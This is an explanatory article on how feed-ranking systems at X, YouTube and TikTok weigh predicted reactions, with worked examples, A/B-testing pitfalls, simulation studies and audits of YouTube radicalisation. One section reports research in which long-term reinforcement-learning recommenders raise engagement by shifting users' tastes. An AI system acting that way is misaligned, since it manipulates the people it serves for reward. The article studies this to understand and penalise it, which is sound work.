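Suppose X is ranking two posts for the same viewer. Post A is a pleasant photograph that people tend to like and scroll past. Post B is a provocation that fewer people like, but many reply to it and more object to it. This example uses invented probabilities and sets all other reactions to zero.

| Predicted reaction | Probability for A | Probability for B | A, 2023 weights | B, 2023 weights | A, August 2026 weights | B, August 2026 weights |
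|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.135 | 0.810 | 0.050 | 0.300 |
| "Not interested" | 0.001 | 0.004 | −0.074 | −0.296 | −0.043 | −0.173 |
| Report | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | −0.037 | −0.295 | −0.023 | −0.187 |
| Score (rounded after adding) | | | 0.074 | 0.239 | 0.033 | −0.040 |

The provocation scores more than three times as high as the photograph with the 2023 weights but comes second with the August 2026 weights, although the viewer and the predictions are the same.

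The reversal comes entirely from the lower reply weight. X's penalties for these two negative reactions shrank between 2023 and 2026, which on its own would have helped post B. If X kept the August penalties but raised the reply weight above about 6.5, B would rank first again.

The 2023 scores in the table include only "not interested" as negative feedback, but the real category would also have included mutes and blocks. If those had added 0.0022 to B's probability of negative feedback and nothing to A's, the two posts would have tied in 2023 as well.

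X would keep Post B as a candidate despite its negative total. It compresses negative scores into a range below all other scores, so the viewer could still reach B if X had few other posts to show.

The example also leaves out viewing time. In 2023 the formula had no term for whether someone would pause over a post, and Narayanan approved, because people pause over things they would never choose to share. The August 2026 formula adds 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. At that weight, B's score would match A's if B's predicted viewing time were about 18 seconds longer than A's. This calculation uses only the published weights, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that X may rescale the predictions before using them. Still, a small weight on viewing time can offset a large one on complaints, because nearly every post gets some viewing time and very few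 are reported.

### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

The weights X released in August multiply the predicted probability that one particular viewer will act, so the formula never counts the likes or reports a post has already received. After the release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code on 14 August, the day after the release, to correct this misreading.

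X also said that likes are on average more than 1,000 times as likely as reports. A report has 468 times the weight of a like, so for an average post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Post A in the example is close to that average, but Post B's chance of a report is one fiftieth of its chance of a like.

Positive weights are also multiplied by the probability of each action. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reported a Business Insider analysis in which a copied link is worth "around 20 points" and the algorithm is mainly focused on shares. But suppose a typical viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.02% chance of copying its link. With a weight of 0.5, the like would add 0.01 to the score, while the copied link would add 0.004.

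X sets these weights partly to make up for how rare an action is, so that even a very unlikely reaction can affect the score. That may be why muting an author has almost twice the weight of blocking one, even though blocking is usually the stronger step. Without knowing how often people do each, an outsider can't tell how much of a weight reflects rarity and how much reflects X's opinion of the reaction.

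Real reports still matter because the model learns from them. According to comments in the code that Antipov describes, a negative reaction mostly affects what X recommends to people who behave similarly. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds that coordinated reports could have an effect through moderation or other systems outside the formula.

### Angry replies, friends and reply bait

A reply can be thanks, a correction or an insult, and the formula gives all of them the same weight. Li and Gao count replies as thoughtful engagement because they take effort to write, and they suggest that X's high weight in 2023 reflected this. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the prediction of replies had been the "largest contributor" to people seeing ragebait, meaning posts written to make people angry, according to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more,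 study finds*. He said X knew that angry replies led to more of the same. Both accounts could be right about different posts. A false news story may spread through quick reposts and an insult through replies, in which case a higher reply weight would hold back the false story and promote the insult. Facebook had faced a similar problem after its 2018 change to favour "meaningful social interactions".

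Bier said X had dealt with the problem by giving the reply prediction a "15x boost" on friends' posts. But the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making it 20, which is only four times as large. The bonus applies only to original posts whose author and viewer follow each other.

In the example, this would lift a friend's photograph from 0.033 to 0.183, far above a stranger's provocation at −0.040, as X intended. But if both posts came from friends, the provocation would score 0.860 and rank well above the photograph. The bonus is worth most on the posts that draw the most replies, whether those replies are friendly or hostile.

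X made a related change to the order of replies in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, the blogger thezvi describes a count of the first 300 items in one For You feed before and after the boost for friends. The share from accounts the person followed rose from 27% to 37%. This is the direction X intended, but comparing one feed at two moments cannot show how much of the rise came from the new weight.

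In late 2026, X introduced labels for posts that fish for replies, meant to remove the reward for replies. According to Mick, X added the labels on 19 November but left them switched off. In early December, it began checking for them in the top 200 posts it was considering for each feed. Similar labels cover posts that push people to share or click. The code also names a check for "copy link bait", which would catch authors who ask readers to copy the link for the 20 points that earns.

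If X labelled post B, the post would lose its whole reply term. With the August weights, its score would fall to −0.340 whether or not the author was a friend, so the label could undo the bonus that friends' provocations receive. The public code doesn't include the final switch, so this is unconfirmed. Mick thinks the switch is on, because X would be unlikely to look up labels for 200 posts each time it builds a feed and then ignore them. How accurately X applies the labels is also unknown. "Reply if you agree" is easy to recognise as bait, but X may not label a provocation that doesn't ask for a response.

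### YouTube: from clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube has been more open than most platforms about changing what its ranking rewards. In 2012 it switched from clicks to expected watch time, which put clickbait at a disadvantage. Suppose a clickbait video has a 10% chance of being clicked and viewers leave after one minute, while a documentary has a 4% chance and viewers stay for eight minutes. Each time YouTube shows the clickbait video, its expected watch time is 0.1 minutes, compared with 0.32 for the documentary, so the documentary ranks higher.

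*On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), by YouTube vice president Cristos Goodrow, reports that views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube began using watch time in its recommendations. YouTube accepted the loss because it thought viewers were getting more from what they watched. If it had still judged changes by the number of views, it would have rejected this one.

Watch time favours videos that are hard to stop watching, including ones that viewers may later regret watching. YouTube therefore started asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict how everyone else would have responded. The ranking uses these predictions alongside clicks, watch time, likes and other signals.

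Survey responses bring stated preferences into the score, but they cover only the question asked. A viewer may give five stars to a video full of false medical claims, because the survey measures whether they liked it, not whether it was true. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't.

YouTube also differed from X in how it combined predictions. Its 2019 paper on choosing the next video describes weighted multiplication instead of addition. Suppose one video scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.1 for satisfaction, and another scores 0.5 for both. With equal weights, the sums are the same, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25, so the second video ranks higher. Multiplying makes it harder for high engagement to compensate for low satisfaction, which addresses part of Li and Gao's objection to sums.

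### TikTok's leaked formula

TikTok has not published its weights, but Ben Smith of The New York Times obtained an internal document in 2021 and described it in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*. Engineers in Beijing had written it to explain the system to colleagues who were not engineers. It gave this formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

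P is again a predicted probability, E(playtime) is the time the person is expected to spend watching, and each V is the value TikTok gives to that reaction. The formula is a weighted sum, like X's. Smith's report did not include the values, so readers cannot tell from it whether TikTok valued comments or viewing time more. The version he printed has no term for reports or "not interested", but the document called the formula highly simplified, so such terms may have been left out.

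According to the document, TikTok's ultimate goal for the formula was to gain more daily users. It aimed to do this by increasing retention (whether people come back) and time spent in the app.

The document also said that a person who keeps getting the one kind of video they like gets bored and closes the app. One remedy it suggested was to give a negative value to videos with a tag the person had already seen that day. This could break up a run of dieting videos by different authors, which X's penalty for repeated authors would not do. But the stated purpose was to prevent boredom, so if people who watch dieting videos don't get bored and leave, TikTok has no reason on those grounds to make the penalty large.

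The document is now five years old, and TikTok may have changed both the formula and its goals.

### How platforms choose the weights

Platforms use A/B tests that run for days or weeks to decide how many likes a reply is worth, because nobody can calculate this from first principles. If users in the group with the new weights come back more often, and measures such as the number of reports have not got worse, the platform applies the new weights to everyone. Engineers then test another set. YouTube's 2019 paper describes its weights as tuned by hand for the best results on both engagement and satisfaction.

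Under this procedure, the platform sets weights according to what its experiments measure, so the choice of measures matters more than any single weight. Messing found an unusual case in Twitter's 2023 code. The company fed its experiment platform, Duck Duck Goose, measures of Elon Musk's personal experience on Twitter, along with measures for lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans. Twitter had used the platform to decide which changes to launch. Messing pointed out that if a change had to affect both parties equally, Twitter might reject a safety feature because one side broke the rules more often. The code does not show whether this happened, and Twitter deleted the part that collected these figures soon after people noticed it.

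Retention takes a long time to measure, and small changes in it are hard to detect, so companies are tempted to use faster measures. Suppose half of all users return the next week and a new set of weights would raise that to 50.1%. A common rule of thumb sets the size of each test group at 16 × variance ÷ difference². The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the difference is 0.001, so each group needs about four million people. Changes in clicks and viewing time show up sooner and in smaller groups, but these measures can rise for bad reasons.

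Kohavi and colleagues reported in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012) that a bug in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave one test group very poor results. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. By those two measures, the broken version looked much better than the working one. Engineers could misjudge a feed in the same way if people scrolled longer because they could not find anything they wanted.

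Short tests also end before people have finished adapting. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) reports that when Google followed users for longer, those who had seen poor advertisements gradually learned to ignore advertisements altogether. Google used the findings to halve the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages, although a short test would have shown only the lost revenue. People can also take months to adapt to a new feed ranking.

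Creators also adapt to ranking changes, and a small test can miss this completely. If 1% of users see a feed that gives more weight to comments, hardly any creators will notice, so the test still ranks posts written for the old weights. Once the change reaches everyone, creators learn what now succeeds and write more posts that start arguments, so users see a mix of posts that the platform never tested.

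## Theory and simulation: why optimising for engagement can go wrong

A ranking system can predict people's reactions accurately, combine them with well-tested weights and still leave its users worse off. Researchers have used mathematical models and simulations to study how this happens. People often act on impulse, so their behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they want. Feedback loops can turn an item's chance lead into a lasting one. A recommender may also change people's tastes, and creators change what they make to suit the ranking.

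### When behaviour misstates what people want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces its model of feeds with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The guest may want the host to refill the bowl or to take it away, and the host cannot tell which from the empty bowl. The model assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so the problems that arise in it do not depend on a conflict between users and advertising revenue.

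In the model, each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stop. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2.
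- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead, for each item viewed.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, which the researchers call moreishness.

A session therefore has a part that the user wants and a part that runs on after system 2 has had enough. On average:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

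The first term in each line comes from the wanted part. The second term makes the session longer but less valuable, because the user gets nothing from those items and loses W on each one. Here are four feeds with v = 1.6 and W = 1:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
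| Longer-lasting interest, not moreish | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |

The last two feeds produce sessions of the same length, so a platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If it makes the moreish feed even slightly more so, the expected value of a visit becomes negative and system 2 stops opening the app. The platform would see engagement rise steadily until the user quit "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement gives the user a value of exactly zero.

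Moreishness can also come with enjoyment. If the value of each item in the example rose by 0.8 × p, the user would be best off at p = 0.5, with a value of 4, but engagement would keep growing until p reached about 0.87, where the value is again zero. A platform could avoid overshooting the user's best point if it had even a little information about what users think on reflection, such as the star ratings that YouTube collects.

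The model may understate the harm, because it assumes that users know roughly how much they will benefit from a visit. Someone who overestimates the benefit would keep opening an app that makes them worse off.

### Requiring replies before likes count in full

Li and Gao apply the same distinction to engagement, treating likes and reposts as quick, system 1 reactions, and replies and quote posts (reposts with a comment added) as thoughtful ones. A weighted sum lets many likes and reposts make up for few replies and quote posts, so they tested whether a different rule would reduce the reach of posts that link to low-credibility websites.

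Li and Gao built a smaller version of the unreleased ranking model behind X's 2023 feed. They trained it on posts from a public collection of about 40 million on the 2024 American election, using 18 features of each post and its author to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes. They kept X's weights for the first three and gave quotes a weight of 2. In the simulation, a post's score determined how many people saw it, and those people reacted at random according to the predictions. Li and Gao adjusted three settings until the simulated reply counts resembled the real ones. As a check, they took the posts with a credibility label and compared the share of exposure that went to low-credibility ones. It was 22.1% in the simulation and 20.6% of the real impressions.

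Their preferred rule keeps the weighted sum but multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1:

new score = old score × 1/(1 + e^(−(R − θ)/s))

R is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, and s sets how sharply the rule takes effect. With θ = 1 and s = 0.5, a post with R = 2 keeps 88% of its score, one with R = 1 keeps half, and one with R = 0 keeps 12%.

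Li and Gao ran this rule and three others on 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts. The table shows how each rule changed the average exposure of low-credibility posts relative to high-credibility ones. For scale, the median post received about 101 exposures under the ordinary sum.

| Rule | Change in relative exposure per post |
|---|---|
| Threshold on predicted replies and quotes | −37.8 |
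| Quick reactions only multiply the score from replies and quotes | −16.1 |
| Penalty for a high ratio of quick to slow reactions | −2.6 |
| Ordinary sum with the reply weight halved | +1.5 |

They also tried 2,083 combinations of weights in the ordinary sum. About 74% of these helped low-credibility posts, and none achieved 80% of the threshold's effect. Ignoring likes and reposts achieved 6.9% of it, and the best combination that kept posts in nearly their original order achieved 24.3%. X's August 2026 weights made no detectable difference.

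On the real platform, low-credibility posts already received about a third as many impressions each as high-credibility posts, so the threshold would put them further behind, although Li and Gao describe it as narrowing a credibility gap. The effect is also smaller than it appears in the table, because the rules compared there can change total exposure. When the researchers held that total fixed, the threshold reduced the low-credibility share by 5.0% and raised the high-credibility share by 3.9%, which implies that the low-credibility share fell from about 44% of exposure to about 42%. Predicted engagement per exposure rose by 17%, so a platform might lose nothing by making the change.

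The threshold did not single out false claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, and the threshold lowered the posts rated misleading slightly less than the others. They also examined 851 posts with Community Notes, X's crowd-written fact-checks. These posts relied less on quick reactions than similar posts without notes, possibly because people reply to false claims to argue with them.

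This casts doubt on the idea that replies show thought. So does the ragebait that X's former head of product blamed on predicted replies. In the earlier example, likes and replies gave the provocation about 4.5 times the pleasant photograph's score under the 2023 weights. The threshold would raise that to about 12 times, because the provocation draws more replies. Li and Gao's model would not correct for this, because it does not predict reports or "not interested" responses.

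In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) sort the reactions almost the other way round. In one of their examples, creators can get quote posts with little effort by using offensive language, while better content gets plain reposts. Li and Gao found results in the same direction when they sorted the four reactions in three other ways. But no sorting of this kind can separate a thoughtful reply from an abusive one, so a platform would have to examine the content of the replies.

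### How an early lead grows

A feedback loop can favour one item over another even if people like both equally. In this example, two videos each get clicks from 10% of the people who see them. After a small trial, video A happens to lead by two clicks. From then on, the platform gives 80% of each round's 1,000 impressions to whichever video has more clicks.

| | Impressions for A | Impressions for B | Total clicks for A | Total clicks for B |
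|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 50 | 50 | 6 | 4 |
| Round 1 | 800 | 200 | 86 | 24 |
| Round 2 | 800 | 200 | 166 | 44 |
| Round 3 | 800 | 200 | 246 | 64 |

A's lead has grown from 2 clicks to 182. The platform could discover the mistake by dividing clicks by impressions, which gives about 10% for both videos, but only because B kept getting some impressions. If A had received all the later impressions, B's record would have stayed at 4 clicks from 50, or 8%, and the platform would have kept rating B as worse.

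The simulation in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (2026) isolates this effect by making users react at random, so a post's quality cannot affect its success. The correlation between early reactions and later exposure quickly reached 0.98 when the feed ranked posts by popularity, but stayed below 0.03 when it recommended what similar users had liked. The effect of an early lead therefore depends heavily on the ranking rule.

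Loops can also form within one person's interests. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models interest in a subject as a number that rises when the person clicks on an item and falls when they see one and ignore it. A person with an interest of 0.4 clicks about 60% of the time, so their interest tends to rise, while at −0.4 they click about 40% of the time and it tends to fall. Interest levels in two subjects that start close together drift apart, and the drift has no limit if the system keeps showing both.

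In this model, a system that predicts a person's interests exactly and always shows the strongest ones will usually drive those interests to extremes fastest. Random recommendations cause the same drift, but slowly. Adding some randomness to an accurate system can slow the drift, or speed it up by uncovering the subjects that reinforce themselves most. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding new items continually and limiting how often each one appears. For someone watching dieting videos, the limit would have to apply to dieting as a subject, because there is always another video about it.

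All of this assumes that clicking strengthens an interest. If people tire of a subject instead, as TikTok supposed in its leaked document, their interest will tend to return to a moderate level.

Simulations of whole markets have produced mixed results. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports that recommendations led individual shoppers to buy a wider range of products but concentrated total sales on fewer of them. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, found that the apparent benefit to individuals depends on the comparison. They used records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, and retrained the recommender at intervals. When they followed people over time, the variety of each person's choices shrank with every recommender tested. At the end of the simulation, however, people who took more recommendations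 could appear to have more varied tastes than those who took fewer.

How often the simulated people took recommendations mainly affected how varied their choices were at the start, rather than how much that variety declined. So the recommender may not have caused all of the decline. When the simulated people chose for themselves, they drew 80% of their options from items that were already popular or that they had chosen before.

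### A popularity ranking tested on people

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested a feedback loop with human participants. Their ranking puts news reports in order of popularity, and each click on a report adds points:

points = (1 + η × h) × m

Here h is 1 if the person also likes or shares the report and 0 if not, so η is the extra reward for active engagement. The left, the centre and the right can have separate rankings. The value of m is 1 in the ranking for the person's own group and 1 − λ in the other two, so at λ = 1 the groups do not affect one another.

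In the first experiment, 432 Americans saw ten reports about the same event in random order and clicked on one. They did this for gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Moving a report up one place made a click about 9% more likely, and people favoured reports from outlets that shared their views. Participants on the far left liked or shared about 50% of the reports they clicked on, compared with about 47% for those on the far right and 30% to 40% for everyone else.

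Those differences matter more when the ranking rewards likes and shares. A hundred clicks from the far left and a hundred from the centre are each worth 100 points when η = 0. When η = 100, the far-left clicks are worth 5,100 points, while those from the centre are worth 3,600 if people there like or share 35% of the time. Reports that appeal to the far left therefore rise in the ranking, and people on the more moderate left see them first.

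The second experiment, with 1,534 participants, used rankings that changed as people responded. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same list. The other used η = 100 and λ = 1. Compared with the clicks-only version, people on the left and right clicked about 20% more on extreme reports from their own side and 15% to 20% less on centrist reports. People in the centre showed no significant change. Centrist reports averaged position 2.4 in the shared list. In the list for the right, they averaged 5.5, while far-right reports averaged 3.2.

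The experiment changed both settings at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations, personalisation had the larger effect on how far apart left and right readers were. Counting a like as 100 extra clicks is also an extreme setting. The researchers ran each version only three times per topic, too few to test the differences between whole runs. Their significance tests therefore rely on clicks within runs, and those clicks influence one another. They measured what people chose to read, not lasting changes in opinion.

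### Recommenders that gain by changing people's tastes

The systems described so far do not plan ahead. Some newer recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which series of actions earns the most reward over time. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) warn that such a system has an incentive to make people easier to satisfy.

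One way to do that is to make them more predictable. In the model, the chance that a user picks a post is proportional to e^(β × value), where a higher β means more consistent choices. If one post has a value of 1 and another 0, a user with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a user with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time. If the system could raise a user's β from 1 to 4 by showing less appealing posts for five rounds, it would earn only 0.5 per round during that time. A system that looks one round ahead would not do it. Over 20 rounds, though, leaving the user alone earns 14.6, while raising β earns 17.2.

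Carroll and colleagues simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. They compared a recommender that optimised for immediate engagement with one trained for long-term engagement. They also measured how much the recommended items would have been worth to people with the users' original tastes, and to people whose tastes had developed under a random feed.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after a random feed |
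|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, from items that had no value when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty prevented most of this shift in tastes but also removed the extra engagement. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' tastes, but less.

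Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that this incentive would have an effect, by making users with certain tastes more predictable. Real platforms may not offer the same opportunity. They also point out that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders cause harmful shifts in practice. Their penalty can also discourage good changes in taste, such as discovering a love of opera through a feed, because these too move a person away from both of the standards in the table.

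### Creators who follow the ranking

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier let creators choose how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks such as clickbait. Both raise engagement, but tricks are cheaper and make the post worse for the user. The platform shows the post with the highest engagement score, as long as the user would get at least zero value from it. In one version of the model:

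engagement = quality + tricks

cost to the creator = quality + 0.1 × tricks

value to the user = 1 + quality − tricks

| Post | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Cost to the creator | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tricks only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Quality only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.65 | 0 |

The post that combines quality with tricks wins. Quality helps its creator mainly because users will tolerate more tricks in a better post. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, when users are alike, posts with more tricks have at least as much quality as posts with fewer. It follows that making tricks harder to use can lower average quality, because creators then have less need for quality to offset them.

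Engagement ranking can be worse for users than choosing posts at random. In this example, creators gain nothing from effort under random selection, so users get ordinary posts worth 1. Under engagement ranking, competition pushes creators towards elaborate posts worth close to 0. Ranking by quality might also produce more engagement, since creators would compete on quality, but a platform can't always observe quality directly.

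In the model, creators receive a fixed reward each time the platform shows their post. Doubling the payment per view would have the same effect as halving the cost of both quality and tricks. Creators could then afford more of each, and users would not necessarily be better off.

The researchers looked for the link between quality and tricks in survey data on tweets. They used likes as a proxy for quality and readers' ratings of the author's anger as a proxy for tricks. The correlation in the ranked feed was positive but weak, at 0.13. Likes are also a form of engagement, so angry tweets may attract more of them whatever their quality. The model also assumes that users can see the tricks before opening a post, but clickbait often works because they can't.

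Creators could also adapt to Li and Gao's threshold by posting things that provoke replies. Li and Gao expect the threshold to be hard to manipulate because replies take effort, but that effort comes from the people replying rather than the creator. X already has labels for posts that solicit replies.

### When simulated users can decline

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues offer a reason to doubt that recommenders generally pull people towards extremes. They simulated 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right, and the extreme topics appealed to fewer people. The recommender offered each user 20 items at a time, chosen from what similar users had consumed.

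When new users picked from the recommendations at random, they saw more and more extreme items wherever they started. For those who began with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps. The researchers then let users favour the items they valued. On average, these users chose extreme items less often than they would have from the whole catalogue, so the recommender reduced consumption of extreme material. The researchers call this the amplification paradox, in which a system can steer an automated account towards extremes while having the opposite effect on people. The same would happen with any niche subject, political or not, such as Japanese carpentry.

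But the simulation keeps people's preferences fixed, which rules out the drift that Jiang and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues describe. It also reports averages, which could hide harm concentrated among the few people who strongly value extreme material. Participants in D'Ignazi and colleagues' study could also choose what to read, yet their reading became more extreme. One reason may be that extreme views were common among them rather than niche. Another is that the study's ranking gave extra weight to likes and shares, which came disproportionately from people with extreme views.

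Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an "existence proof". It shows that a few plausible assumptions can explain why automated accounts and real users give different results, but not that they do so on YouTube. They did not test how the result changes with other settings. Carroll and colleagues' simulation likewise shows that a recommender can benefit from changing people's tastes, without showing that any existing one does.

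Estimating the size of an effect requires real data, and the estimate still depends on what the simulation holds constant. Li and Gao matched their simulation to real posts but did not let the ranking model, the users or the authors adapt, so their 5% reduction describes only the immediate effect of the new rule. D'Ignazi and colleagues tested their model by using behaviour from their first experiment to predict the results of the second. Across the eight combinations of topic and ranking, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.88. This is good evidence that the model describes how people pick one report from a list of ten, but weaker evidence about how they use a feed they scroll through every day.

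## Audits with test accounts and donated data: what feeds show

Researchers collect the output of live feeds to find out what people received, because code and simulations can show only what a ranking might do to a post. Nearly all outside scrutiny of algorithms relies on outputs. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code, and that one did not examine a recommender system. An audit of outputs can show how a system behaves, but usually not why.

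### How the two designs work

Researchers usually give a test account (often called a sock puppet) a history by having it watch chosen videos, then record what the platform offers it. If two accounts differ only in that history, the history probably explains any consistent difference between their feeds.

Keeping everything else equal takes some effort. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues gave every account its own Android phone, faked the phone's GPS location and routed its traffic through a server that matched that location. They factory-reset the phones after each week. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran its accounts on machines inside the country and used each account only once, so that one run could not affect the next.

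Some audits deliberately start with no viewing history. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), which covers the French presidential campaign of 2022, bots opened YouTube's national news section in a browser without cookies, picked a video at random and let autoplay choose the next ones. This method tests what YouTube offers a new viewer, but not what it offers someone whose activity it has tracked for years.

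The main weakness of test accounts is that they don't behave like real users. *AutoLike* (2025) notes that most follow fixed scripts, such as liking every post with a certain hashtag. People get bored, skip things and arrive from links elsewhere, and few watch a hundred videos in a row from one political camp.

Donated data come from real people rather than test accounts. These people install a browser plug-in or agree to let a company log what they visit. A log of visits contains only what people clicked on, but a plug-in can also record the recommendations they passed over. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, found only two studies that had used a plug-in.

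Donors also choose to take part, and the people researchers most want to study may be the least willing. They are rare to begin with. In one large American panel, about 1.1% of viewing histories consisted mostly of far-right news. At that rate, a study with 500 volunteers would include five or six such people, even if they were as willing to donate as everyone else.

### Early audits of radicalisation on YouTube

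By 2019, journalists and campaigners were claiming that YouTube gradually led viewers to the far right. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) was the first large test of this claim. The researchers compared ordinary media channels with three political groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcasters who discuss contentious subjects. The "Alt-lite" flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies holding them, and the "Alt-right" promotes ideas such as a white ethnostate.

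"Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube" used 72 million comments as evidence of what people had watched. It tracked people who commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite channels, the two groups milder than the Alt-right, in 2017 and were still commenting in 2018. About 12% of them commented on an Alt-right video in 2018, compared with under 4% of those who had started with media channels. Most of the 12% commented on only one or two such videos. These figures show that some viewers moved towards more extreme channels, but they don't show whether recommendations caused the move.

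Researchers collected more than two million YouTube recommendations and simulated a viewer who follows five in a row at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the viewer reached an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts by following suggested channels, and about once in 2,000 by following suggested videos. The second figure is an overestimate, because more than 75% of the video recommendations led to channels outside the study and the simulation ignored them.

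The recommendations were not personalised, so a viewer with a long far-right history might have seen quite different ones. YouTube also changed its system in 2019 and said the changes had cut watch time on borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Nobody outside the company can now rerun the older version to check which claims about it were right.

### Trained accounts

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) added personalisation in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. They trained each of 100,000 accounts by playing 100 videos from one of five political categories, for 30 seconds per video. They then recorded each account's homepage and followed the "up next" recommendation up to 20 times.

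To place videos on a political scale, they looked at who had shared them on Twitter and which prominent partisan accounts those people followed:

slant = (R − L)/(R + L)

R and L are the numbers of right-wing and left-wing accounts followed by the people who shared a video. If R is 30 and L is 10, the video's slant is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or 0.5. The scale runs from −1 to +1, and the researchers called anything at 0.6 or above "very right".

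YouTube recommended videos that matched an account's politics. The first video on the homepage was very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left for 58.0% of the very-left ones. But 16.2% of the very-left accounts had a right-leaning video in first place.

The recommendations barely became more extreme as the accounts followed them. Among videos that matched the account's side, the average slant went from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones. Recommendations from channels on published lists of conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic sources became more common as the accounts kept following recommendations, but never made up more than 2.5% of the total. Even so, more than 32% of accounts encountered at least one such recommendation.

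Those last two figures are compatible because small chances accumulate over many recommendations. If each of 20 recommendations has a 2% chance of coming from such a channel, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. So a platform that describes this material as a tiny share of recommendations and a critic who says a third of accounts receive it can both be right.

However, Haroon and colleagues' accounts had watched only one kind of political video. Earlier studies of real viewing histories found that, on average, radical viewing did not increase over time or within a session. They also found that people who watched radical videos tended to visit similar sites outside YouTube.

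### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined the two designs in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected 125 viewing histories, 32 centrist and 93 far right to varying degrees, from the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans.

For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. Then they separated:

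- The control bot watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched.
- Another bot always took the top suggestion in the sidebar.
- Another picked at random from the first 30 sidebar suggestions.
- The last picked at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

The researchers subtracted the partisanship of a rule-following bot's videos from that of the control bot's:

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the recommender supplied

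Suppose the person's next 60 videos average 0.15 on the study's scale, where the far right begins at 0.16, and the sidebar bot's videos average 0.05. The researchers attribute the difference of 0.10 to the person's own choices. If the recommender had been pulling the person to the right, the difference would be negative.

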